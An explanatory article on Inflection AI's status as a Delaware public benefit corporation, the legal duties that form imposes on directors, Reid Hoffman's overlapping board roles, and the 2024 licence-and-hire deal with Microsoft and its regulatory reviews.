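# Inflection AI as a Delaware public benefit corporation

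## Inflection AI and the public benefit it promised

Inflection AI is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, best known for its chatbot, Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan founded it in March 2022. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter (the founding document filed with the state) names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' interests. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including Suleyman and Simonyan, and paid to license its technology, but did not buy the company.

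OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations today. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that how the form will work in companies potentially worth trillions of dollars is "uncharted territory". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. Inflection, a smaller company, faced such a decision early, or at least one in which the interests of investors, staff and the public could have conflicted. Much of the record is private. The fullest official account is a merger decision by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which removed the prices and many whole sentences before publishing it.

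### The company, its chatbot and its money

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the founders described their venture as an "AI-first consumer products company". Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and had later been a vice president at Google. Simonyan, the chief scientist, was a former DeepMind researcher. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, sat on the board. Suleyman had joined Greylock in January 2022, and the firm incubated the new company.

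Pi, short for "personal intelligence", came out on 2 May 2023, and its makers stressed its limits. "There are many things it won't do," Suleyman told Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*. Pi did not write code, school essays or marketing plans. It talked, asked questions and offered sympathy, and it could remember about 100 turns of a conversation, which ChatGPT at the time could not do from one session to the next. Inflection trained it to keep its answers short, partly to reduce the chance that it would say something inappropriate. The company planned for Pi to perform tasks for the user later, as a kind of chief of staff.

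Pi was free. Suleyman told Kahn that Inflection would probably charge a subscription in future, because a company that earns its money from users has less reason to sell their data or attention. In a podcast that Greylock published on 10 May 2023, Hoffman said that a chatbot built to keep people talking for as long as possible could work against their interests. Suleyman added that romantic relationships were off limits for Pi. These commitments were more specific than anything in the company's stated public benefit, but the founders made them in interviews.

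On 29 June 2023 Inflection AI announced that it had raised $1.3 billion and was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 processors, then the leading AI chip, with Nvidia and the computing company CoreWeave. The company called it the largest AI cluster in the world, though installation was still under way. VentureBeat put the size of a cluster Meta had announced in May at 16,000 processors. Shin and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I* that Suleyman said the cluster would let Inflection train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Inflection's model at the time, Inflection-1, trailed GPT-4, though the company said it beat the model behind the free version of ChatGPT on a range of tasks.

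Microsoft had been an investor from the start. The $225 million that Inflection raised in early 2022 came from Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, among others. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the musician will.i.am also invested. In the 2023 round, Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates and Schmidt returned as leading investors and Nvidia joined them, bringing the total raised to $1.525 billion.

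The $4 billion valuation usually cited for this round comes from press reports. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* (2023) attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the deal and said the company would not disclose how much of the money was cash. A Reuters story, excerpted on Forge's *Inflection AI stock* page, described the investment as a mix of cash and cloud credit. If so, Inflection could spend part of the $1.3 billion only on computing.

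Several of the investors also had other business with Inflection. Nvidia made its chips. Microsoft was its cloud provider, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*, and the CMA found that Microsoft had also given it a line of credit. Microsoft had all these ties to Inflection well before 2024, while it also sold a competing chatbot, now called Copilot, and was the main backer of OpenAI.

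The CMA found that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbot websites and that Inflection, unlike many competitors, had not managed to materially increase or sustain its user numbers.

### What a public benefit corporation is

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that is "intended to produce a public benefit" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. A PBC's charter must identify at least one specific benefit. The law defines benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. Artistic, religious, economic and technological effects all qualify.

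A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose stockholders can receive dividends and sell their shares at a gain, whereas a nonprofit has no owners to pay. Delaware law bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. People often confuse PBCs with "B Corps", which are companies that B Lab, a private organisation, has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards. A PBC's charter or bylaws may require it to obtain outside certification, but Delaware law does not. Inflection's founders mentioned no such certification when they explained their choice of legal form.

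### The stated benefit, clause by clause

In *An Inflection point*, a short post on the company's website, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) say Inflection's purpose is to develop AI products and technologies that make people more productive and improve "human well-being". The company must also respect individual freedoms, work for the common good, and ensure that its products "widely benefit current and future generations".

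The post *An inflection point* (2023) and Suleyman's own copy of it are both dated 8 March 2023, but the text as it stands almost certainly dates from about 2 May. In it, the founders announce that they are releasing Pi "today", and Kahn wrote on 3 May 2023 that Pi had debuted the day before. The CMA also dates the release to May, and Hoffman wrote on 10 May that Pi had come out the week before. VentureBeat recalled that in March the *Financial Times* was still describing Inflection as a company without a product. The source of the March date is unclear. It may be a slip, since Suleyman's original post launching the company appeared exactly a year earlier, on 8 March 2022.

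A chatbot that Inflection knew was making its users lonelier or more anxious would be hard to reconcile with the "well-being" in its stated purpose, and a business model built on compulsive use might conflict with it for the same reason. But the purpose also includes productivity and doesn't rank the two, so an office tool that drafts invoices faster without improving anyone's mood would fit as well as a supportive companion. A switch from consumers to business customers would fit too. The verb "develop" may be slightly more restrictive, because a company that stopped making anything and lived off old licences would have trouble saying that it was still pursuing this purpose.

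Respect for individual freedoms looks most like a prohibition, one that would count against selling a tool for mass surveillance or covertly manipulating people with what they confide in Pi. But the founders did not list the freedoms they had in mind, and freedoms conflict. For example, Pi refuses to play a romantic partner, which limits what an adult user may do with it. Presumably no director would have regarded that as a breach, which suggests that the phrase leaves much to the directors' judgement.

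Working for the common good excludes very little unless someone defines it. At most, it would rule out a product that serves its buyers by injuring everyone else, such as software for running frauds at scale. Most contested decisions in an AI company are harder. For example, directors could believe in good faith that either releasing or withholding a powerful model serves the common good.

The reference to current and future generations comes closest to addressing the worry that advanced AI might do lasting or catastrophic damage, since a product that endangered later generations could hardly benefit them. But the promise concerns the benefits of "our products" and does not mention the risks of research or training. It does not cover whether Inflection should train a model ten times the size of GPT-4 or what tests such a model should pass. The word "widely" applies more plainly to price and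 access. A personal AI that only the rich could afford would not be widely beneficial. Free access to Pi served that aim, although the phrase is not a promise to keep Pi free.

The omissions from the stated purpose matter more than any of these readings for understanding what the company owed the public. The purpose does not mention safety or set any standard for it, although the founders wrote in the same post that the moment called for a "responsible, safety-first approach" and that this was why they had made Inflection a PBC. It also does not mention Pi or any group of users the company must keep serving. It puts no limit on selling the company or licensing its technology, and it does not require the people who build the technology to stay.

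Inflection was not unusual in defining its public benefit broadly. Anthropic's charter, which Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, commits that company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This sets no measurable standard either, but it applies the word "responsibly" to the development work itself, and a director or stockholder could cite that word.

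### Why the founders chose the form

Suleyman said on the Greylock podcast that he and Hoffman had discussed for years how to give an organisation an incentive "to do the right thing". An ordinary company answers to its stockholders. Suleyman wanted the company to also consider the interests of its users and of non-users affected by its product, and he described the PBC form as obliging directors to balance all these interests with those of stockholders. Hoffman emphasised the freedom the form gives directors. He said that directors of an ordinary company must base decisions on stockholders' interests, with some flexibility over the short and long term, while directors of a PBC can act to sustain a mission.

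Whether the public benefit corporation form obliges directors to consider the public in practice, or mainly permits them to, depends on how stockholders can enforce the directors' duty. If it mainly gives permission, it helps directors who already want to put the mission ahead of a better price but does little about directors who do not.

Inflection's founders made limited claims for the PBC and did not present it as a guarantee. Suleyman called it "a kind of experimental structure" that would not solve every problem and might create some of its own, but he valued it as a "north star" for Inflection. In their post, the founders acknowledged that PBCs do not fix all the limitations of traditional corporations and called them "a modest step in the right direction". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on the risks and benefits of releasing AI models openly, cited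 Anthropic and Inflection as signs of momentum towards the form.

### The missing charter

Inflection's charter contains the legally binding statement of its public benefit, but no public copy of the charter has come to light. The wording is known only from the founders' post. They put it in quotation marks, which suggests they copied it from a legal document, but outsiders can't confirm that the quotation is exact or complete without the charter. The charter would also show whether Inflection was a PBC from the start or became one later.

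Delaware supplies copies of charters on request, so Inflection's can in principle be obtained. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, bases its valuation estimates on charters that companies submit, and its page on Inflection lists terms of the kind found in a charter. Investors in May 2022 paid $5.00 a share, at a valuation of $1.2 billion, and were entitled to get their money back before holders of common stock received anything. The page does not include a purpose clause, however, and its table of funding rounds stops in 2022. Companies commonly amend their charters when they issue a new class of preferred stock, so the 2023 round may well have produced a later version.

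Amendments can change the stated benefit. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's successive charters and found that the present wording had replaced the 2021 phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Inflection may also have amended its charter, or it may only have become looser in describing itself. After the Microsoft deal the new chief executive, Sean White, still called Inflection a "Public Benefit Company" in *Redefining the Future of AI*. By June 2026 Inflection AI's website described its "public benefit mission" as improving human well-being and productivity through AI, with no mention of freedoms, the common good or future generations. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), a disclosure under Californian law, gives the mission as creating "human-centered AI models" that combine emotional with raw intelligence. Only the filings in Delaware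 would show whether the three conditions of 2023 still bind the company.

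## What the form required and who governed Inflection

Delaware law sets most of the duties of a PBC's directors, so those duties can be described even without Inflection's charter. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, under *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Suleyman had described the form as obliging directors to consider the public, while Hoffman had stressed the freedom it gives them. The statute does contain an obligation, but so few people can enforce it, and on such narrow grounds, that Hoffman's description is closer to how the form works.

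### From the charter to a lawsuit

A PBC's charter must name the public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. The company's name can leave this out, as "Inflection AI, Inc." does, but the company must then tell anyone it issues shares to that it is a PBC. Share certificates and notices of stockholder meetings must also state this. Microsoft and the other investors should therefore have known that Inflection's directors did not work for stockholders alone, unless the company became a PBC only after they had invested.

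The directors' central duty, under section 365(a), is to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The statute does not assign weights to these interests or define who is materially affected. At Inflection, that group would surely have included Pi's users and probably the staff. If the board had considered charging for Pi, stockholders stood to gain revenue, but users who could not pay would have lost access, and the aim that Inflection's products "widely benefit" people would have favoured a free version. The board could have decided either way and still met its duty, provided it weighed these interests.

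Under the safe harbour in section 365(b), a director's balancing decision satisfies the director's duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision is informed if the director found out and considered the facts that matter to it, and disinterested if, broadly, the director had no personal stake or competing loyalty that could sway it. The third condition is very easy to meet, since only a decision that nobody sensible would defend fails it. A court therefore looks mostly at how the directors decided. A director who studied what a deal would do to users, and then voted for it because it paid investors well, would normally be protected.

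At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a benefit statement. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the stated benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so a board that sets low objectives can report success. The company must publish the statement only if its charter or bylaws require it.

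If Inflection was a PBC from its founding in March 2022, its first benefit statement was due around March 2024, the month of the Microsoft deal. No such statement has become public, but the company may have written one, since it had to give it only to its stockholders.

Stockholders can also bring a balancing suit, a lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Inflection was private, so its stockholders needed the full 2%, which was worth very roughly $80 million at the company's reported valuation of $4 billion. A former employee with a small holding would have had to join with other stockholders to reach the threshold.

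Users and the public cannot bring such a suit, because the statute limits these suits to stockholders. It also provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone whom Pi had made lonelier might have a claim under consumer law, but could not sue the directors for neglecting human well-being. Legislators would understandably want such a limit, since almost anyone could claim an interest in a benefit as broad as Inflection's. The subchapter doesn't make a public official responsible for enforcement either, whereas state attorneys general oversee charities. This leaves enforcement to large stockholders, whose own financial interests are among those the directors must balance. An investor who has just received a good price has little reason to sue over what the deal did to users, although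 some investors do care about a company's mission.

### What changed in 2020

Delaware's 2020 amendments to the subchapter made the form easier to abandon. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required a PBC to get the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to remove its public benefit from the charter or to merge into a company without a similar one ("Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights"). An ordinary corporation needed the same approval to become a PBC. The 2020 amendments removed both requirements.

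Under the general rule for charter amendments, which now applies, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. Stockholders with 40% of the votes could once have kept a company a PBC against everyone else's wishes, but they would now lose. A charter can set a higher threshold or give one class of stock a veto. Whether Inflection's charter did either is unknown.

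The amendments also dealt with directors who own stock. Founders and investors usually hold shares in the companies they direct, and a critic could argue that this means they are never disinterested when balancing stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit. If courts had agreed, few startup directors could have relied on the safe harbour. Section 365(c) now provides that owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. Hoffman's shares in Inflection would therefore not have disqualified him automatically. The section does not similarly protect a director who also sits on the board of the other company in a deal.

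Section 365(c) also limits directors' liability for damages. Delaware allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2020, a failure to balance the interests properly by a director without a conflict has not counted as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. Before then, a PBC had to write that protection into its charter. A suit over balancing against directors without conflicts may therefore lead to a court order but no damages from them.

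The legislature also broadened the 2% threshold for lawsuits. In the 2017 code, the section was headed "Derivative suits", which are suits that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. The current section covers individual, derivative and any other type of action, so a small stockholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing in their own name.

All of these changes were in force before Inflection existed, and they still applied in March 2024. The section headings in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* (2023) match today's, and the current code's history notes list no later amendment to these sections. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Delaware Court of Chancery first addressed the balancing duty in a change of control in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. Inflection's directors therefore had no ruling in March 2024 on how the statute applied to a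 deal of that kind.

### Inflection's board and voting power

Hoffman is the only Inflection director whose seat is well documented. The CMA described him as a board member but gave only executive titles for Suleyman and Simonyan. Suleyman probably sat on the board too, as founding chief executives usually do, but the CMA's description does not confirm it. On the day of the deal, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Hoffman would stay on as a director. CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders* attributed this news to Inflection's own post.

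No full list of the board in March 2024 has been found, though the names are probably on file. Delaware corporations name their directors in annual reports to the state. The notice that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after raising money privately also asks for directors' names. Inflection filed such a notice for its $225 million round. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Inflection AI raises $225M in funding* (2022) reported that the notice did not disclose the investors.

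Slightly more is known about who owned the company. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) disclosed two holdings connected with Hoffman. Reprogrammed Interchange LLC and entities affiliated with Greylock each held less than 10% of Inflection's equity when the deal was signed, so together they held less than 20%. Even if Hoffman controlled both holdings, these figures do not show how many votes he had, because startups often issue founders shares that carry several votes each.

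The stakes of Suleyman, Simonyan, Nvidia, Gates, Schmidt and Microsoft are not publicly known. The CMA spoke to some of Inflection's investors but removed most of the section about them from the published decision. It concluded that the March 2024 deal had brought part of Inflection's business under Microsoft's control, which suggests that Microsoft's earlier investment had not done so. Microsoft could still have held a large minority stake, or rights that startup investors commonly negotiate, such as appointing a director or vetoing some decisions.

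Nothing public shows that Inflection had a trust, a board seat reserved for someone independent of the founders and investors, or a safety committee. The founders' post about the company's legal form mentioned none of these. Anthropic, also a PBC, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Delaware law permits such arrangements but does not require them. Without one, the people who balance the public's interests against the investors' may all be founders and investors, as they may have been at Inflection.

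It is also unknown who voted on Inflection's deal with Microsoft, whether anyone abstained, and what the directors read about the deal's effect on users. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the directors were informed and disinterested, as the safe harbour requires.

### Hoffman's two board seats

Hoffman had ties to Inflection, Microsoft and Greylock, one of Inflection's main investors. He co-founded Inflection, served as a director and invested his own money in it. He had also been a Microsoft director since 2017, joining the board after the company bought LinkedIn. He had worked at Greylock since 2009, as a general partner until 2023 and then as a partner.

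His duties to the two companies conflicted. In any negotiation between them, a Microsoft director should want Microsoft to pay less and an Inflection director should want it to pay more. Before the deal, the companies competed for chatbot users and AI researchers, and each had plans that would have interested the other.

Hoffman had already resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing potential conflicts with Greylock's AI investments and his role at Inflection (GeekWire, 2026). He may not have left entirely by choice. Fortune (2024) cited a Semafor report that he was "privately unhappy" about being asked to leave. He kept his seat on Microsoft's board, however.

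Governance experts criticised the arrangement three months before the Microsoft deal. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, described Hoffman and other venture capitalists who sat on the boards of technology companies while backing their rivals. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," said Charles Elson, founding director of a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors said each of these directors should choose one company and give up the other seat to someone independent.

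Microsoft and Hoffman did not comment to Meyer. Douglas Chia, a senior fellow at Rutgers Law School, gave the usual defence, though he was describing common practice and not defending Hoffman in particular. A director discloses the conflict, and the board usually lets the director keep both roles and recuse themselves by leaving the room when the conflict comes up. Chia also gave the argument against recusal, that the director still knows too much confidential information about both companies. Minow thought recusal unlikely to be enough because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". If she is right, a Microsoft director with a rival AI company would have to sit out most of a board meeting.

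David Berger, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, offered a more sympathetic view. He told Meyer that many people in Silicon Valley believe the spread of knowledge between companies creates value, and that boards often recruit such directors for what they know about the industry. A board has to decide whether that expertise is worth the risk and whether it trusts the director not to misuse what they learn. This is a reasonable argument for having Hoffman on Microsoft's board in general, but it is weaker once Microsoft starts negotiating with his own company.

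Meyer also wrote that the overlap was legal because the federal ban on shared directors, section 8 of the Clayton Act, covers only publicly traded companies. The ban covers private companies too, but it exempts companies whose competing sales are very small. Inflection may well have qualified, since Pi was free.

When Microsoft announced the deal, Fortune observed that Hoffman would no doubt have had to recuse himself from an acquisition, but that this was not one. According to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement, he took no part in any portion of the Microsoft board or committee meetings held to review and approve the transaction. The disclosure describes the transaction only as a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and omits the price and the hiring of Inflection's staff. Microsoft repeated the disclosure in several quarterly reports, according to the National Legal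 and Policy Center's *Does Reid Hoffman Have an Undisclosed Conflict of Interest*. The group, which campaigned against Hoffman's re-election, contrasted these disclosures with Microsoft's silence about his interest in Anthropic, another Greylock investment.

The proxy statement is good evidence that Hoffman did not help approve the deal for Microsoft, but it does not show whether he also abstained at Inflection. If he took part in Inflection's decision while serving on Microsoft's board, he would have had trouble claiming to be disinterested, so he might have lost the safe harbour for that decision.

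Recusal from those meetings also could not remove what Hoffman already knew. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025) reported that he and Suleyman had met in the autumn of 2023 to discuss Inflection's uncertain future. He was then a director of Microsoft, which competed with Inflection, lent it money and would soon hire its staff. No public evidence suggests that he passed on anything confidential, but Chia's worry was about his position, which recusal from the final vote would not have changed.

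Hoffman remained on both boards after the deal. Microsoft's proxy statement of October 2024 still listed him as a director of Inflection, and Microsoft's stockholders re-elected him in December 2025. According to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), he told the company on 2 June 2026 that he would not stand again, and his decision was not due to any disagreement with management. He said he wanted to concentrate on Manas AI, a drug-discovery company he co-founded. His term runs until the annual meeting, which is scheduled for 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page.

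## The March 2024 agreements with Microsoft, step by step

Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024 and announced their deal on 19 March. Microsoft took the staff and a licence but no shares, making this a licence-and-hire deal, or "reverse acquihire" in Silicon Valley slang. Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection and its equity holders had given up the right to sue over them.

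### From letter of intent to announcement

The CMA removed the dates of the negotiations from its decision, but its footnotes still give the dates of many of the companies' internal documents. In the letter of intent of 1 March, the two companies made a commitment meant to keep the team together. Its terms are redacted. A presentation to Microsoft's board, dated 12 March, covered the value of the deal, the waiver of legal claims and the work the Inflection team would do at Microsoft.

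Inflection's board seems to have met the next day. Two of the CMA's footnotes link to a file named "Project Infinity - Board Meeting - March 13, 2024". "Infinity" also appears in the title of an agreement the parties executed on 18 March, so it was probably the deal's code name. The CMA cites two slides from the meeting when it discusses Inflection's plans to sell to businesses. Nothing else about the meeting is public, including who attended and whether the directors voted.

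The agreement of 18 March was apparently the one on transition services. On 19 March, Suleyman explained the deal to Inflection's staff and both companies announced it. Inflection AI's post *The new Inflection* (2024) described a "renewed emphasis" on supplying AI models to businesses and said that two of the three founders were leaving for Microsoft. It did not mention that almost everyone else was leaving too, or that Microsoft was paying.

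### The five parts of the deal

Microsoft offered jobs to most of Inflection's employees and to one person who had a job offer from Inflection. The number is redacted. The technology news site The Information put the staff at 70. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, gave a range of 50 to 70 in Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division for consumer products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

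The first step was the Waiver and Release Agreement, under which Inflection and its equity holders gave up any claims against Microsoft over soliciting and hiring the staff, in return for a payment. A company that loses nearly all its staff to a competitor at once may have grounds to sue, and so may its investors. The CMA found that this agreement was a condition for the job offers and for the other agreements. This gave the investors some leverage, because Microsoft wanted their signatures before it would go ahead. It is unclear from the published decision whether every equity holder had to sign.

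The licence covered all of Inflection's existing intellectual property relevant to chatbots and to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. It was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking litigation. A Microsoft source similarly told The Information, in a passage quoted in Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee*, that the licence would protect Microsoft from lawsuits by Inflection's investors even if it never used the software. On this account, the licence worked partly as a second waiver. Microsoft could also sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, its cloud service.

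Microsoft also enlarged its line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. The Information reported that the renegotiated line was $140 million, partly to pay for Microsoft's services. Finally, under the transition services agreement, Microsoft lent Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired away to provide technical support, because Inflection's new staff needed help from the people who had built its systems.

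Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. The CMA treated this as part of the deal's overall effect, but the details are redacted, and it is unclear whether the clusters included Inflection's own Nvidia cluster. Siegler noted that the 22,000 chips in Inflection's cluster, at $30,000 each, would cost $660 million, close to what Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection. Siegler hinted that this might not be a coincidence, but no public document connects the two figures.

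### What Microsoft paid and what investors were promised

The prices come from press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources. The Information reported a total of about $650 million. Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $33 million for the waiver, and that both companies confirmed the licence figure. A Bloomberg story in the Daily Maverick (2024) put the waiver at around $30 million.

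Those sums exclude what Microsoft paid the people it hired. A person with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that it was probably worth more than $1 billion with their compensation included. A Microsoft source said that Suleyman's package included stock vesting over ten years and depended partly on how much of Inflection he owned. If so, Suleyman received some of the value of his Inflection shares through his Microsoft pay.

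Inflection told investors that they would recover all their money and more, The Information reported. Those who had invested in the 2022 round would receive $1.50 for each dollar, and those in the 2023 round $1.10. Applied to everything raised in each round, these rates give the following sums:

| Funding round | Amount raised | Return per dollar | Implied payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $225 million | $1.50 | $337.5 million |
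| 2023 | $1,300 million | $1.10 | $1,430 million |
| Total | $1,525 million | | $1,767.5 million |

Microsoft's $653 million is about $1.11 billion short of that total. To pay both rounds in cash without borrowing, Inflection would have needed to find that difference elsewhere, nearly three-quarters of all the money it had raised. The Information wrote that Inflection had probably not spent much of its capital, while VentureBeat wrote that it had spent "a good chunk". Part of the 2023 round had reportedly come as cloud credit, which Inflection could not simply hand back to investors as cash. According to Bloomberg, Inflection was also seeking a partial refund from CoreWeave, its computing supplier, so it had probably already spent some of the money on computing. Full cash repayment of both rounds looks unlikely.

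The reported budget for buying back shares makes it look even less likely. An internal document that Fast Company saw put the expected cost at $380 million, at $1.50 per dollar of equity. At that rate, Inflection could have bought out about $253 million of investment, slightly more than the 2022 round. After paying that round in full, it would have had $42.5 million left, enough to repay about 3% of the 2023 round at $1.10 per dollar. Even if Inflection had put all of Microsoft's $653 million towards investors, the money left after paying the 2022 round would have covered only about 22% of the 2023 round.

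The figures fit together if the $380 million was mainly for the first round. This is consistent with a Reuters report by Hu and Varghese, *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, which named Greylock, the hedge fund Dragoneer and "some other investors" as those receiving 1.5 times their money. Investors in the second round may have received unspent cash, cancelled credits or payments spread over later years. Microsoft and Nvidia, which were both investors and suppliers, may have settled on different terms.

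It is also unclear who kept their shares. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reported that investors would be repaid and also keep equity. This is hard to reconcile with a buyback, unless it covered only some investors or some of their shares. No public document shows what Inflection eventually paid, or to whom.

### Hiring people or acquiring a business

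Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was never an option. It already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Inflection had struggled to develop its business, and Microsoft argued that Pi had so few users that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models. The deal let the departing team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while the remaining company turned to business customers. Someone told the CMA that Inflection was considering other ideas, including a business model based on corporate customers, until Suleyman wanted something, but the passage is heavily redacted and omits what he wanted. Inflection then decided that the deal was "the right thing to do".

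The legal dispute was over whether this amounted to a merger. Microsoft argued that employees had each chosen to resign and accept individual offers. No offer depended on anyone else accepting, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. Inflection still owned its products and technology and could license them to anyone, so Microsoft did not control what became of them. In Microsoft's view, it had acquired "factors of production", as any company does when it recruits staff, rather than a business.

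UK merger law applies when a buyer gains control of an "enterprise", meaning all or part of a business's activities, even if the buyer does not acquire the company itself. Hiring staff or buying equipment on the open market does not count. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained something extra because these people and assets had already worked together, and whether part of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft.

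The CMA answered yes to both. Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared know-how that could start work on Microsoft's products immediately. It could not have assembled such a team by recruiting people one at a time. The CMA considered the team enough to make up an enterprise even without the licence, because models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep developing them. Inflection had needed to borrow back its former engineers, which supported this view. To the objection that the job offers were separate, the CMA replied that most of the team had still moved together.

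Microsoft was right that Inflection kept Pi and could decide its future. This did not contradict the CMA's finding, which required only that part of the business had moved. The CMA's argument about the team is persuasive for a company that mainly developed new models, but less so for the parts of the business that could run on existing ones.

### Clearance in the UK and reviews elsewhere

The CMA invited comments in April 2024, opened its formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). Inflection's UK turnover was too small to give the CMA jurisdiction, so the regulator relied instead on a test that applies when the merging businesses together supply at least 25% of a service. Counting OpenAI's ChatGPT with Microsoft's Copilot, it estimated that the businesses together received 60–70% of UK visits to a selection of chatbot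 websites, with Inflection's Pi contributing between 0 and 5%.

The CMA cleared the deal because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial reduction in competition in chatbots or foundation models. Inflection had been a weak competitor. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the comparison, well behind the ninth. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection, and many rivals knew little about it. Inflection considered itself a leader in making chatbots emotionally intelligent, but the CMA thought competitors could easily copy such features if users came to value them. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA contacted saw nothing distinctive in its offer. The CMA did not assess whether the deal served Inflection's stated benefit, because merger control does not cover that question.

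The European Commission (2024) also regarded the agreements as a merger in substance. In its view, they gave Microsoft everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for models and chatbots. The deal was too small for automatic EU review, so the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. But on 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that national authorities cannot refer a merger they lack the power to review themselves. The Dutch authority, ACM, said it had no such power over this deal. All seven states withdrew, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

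Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then considered the case under German law. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the deal a "de facto takeover". It had examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, and found that the deal was worth more than €400 million. This official finding supports at least the scale of the reported payments. But Pi had too few German users for the authority to have jurisdiction, so the authority closed the case in November 2024.

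The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began asking how and why the companies had negotiated the deal, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Companies generally had to report acquisitions worth $119.5 million or more to US authorities. Microsoft told GeekWire that it was confident it had complied with the reporting law. American practice generally treats an exclusive licence, but not a non-exclusive one, as an acquisition of assets, which may be why Microsoft thought it had nothing to report.

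The FTC has not announced an outcome on Inflection. Its chair said on 16 January 2026 that the agency would investigate acquihires by large technology companies, according to a letter from US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026). A broader FTC investigation of Microsoft's cloud software and AI products was still under way in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*, 2026). The inquiries in the UK, the EU and Germany ended without requiring the companies to change the deal.

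### Inflection after the founders left

White took over on the day of the announcement, and the company presented a new management team in May 2024. Inflection had promised Pi's users "no immediate changes" and said it would not share their data with third parties without explicit consent. In May it announced it would remove Pi from WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, according to Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders*.

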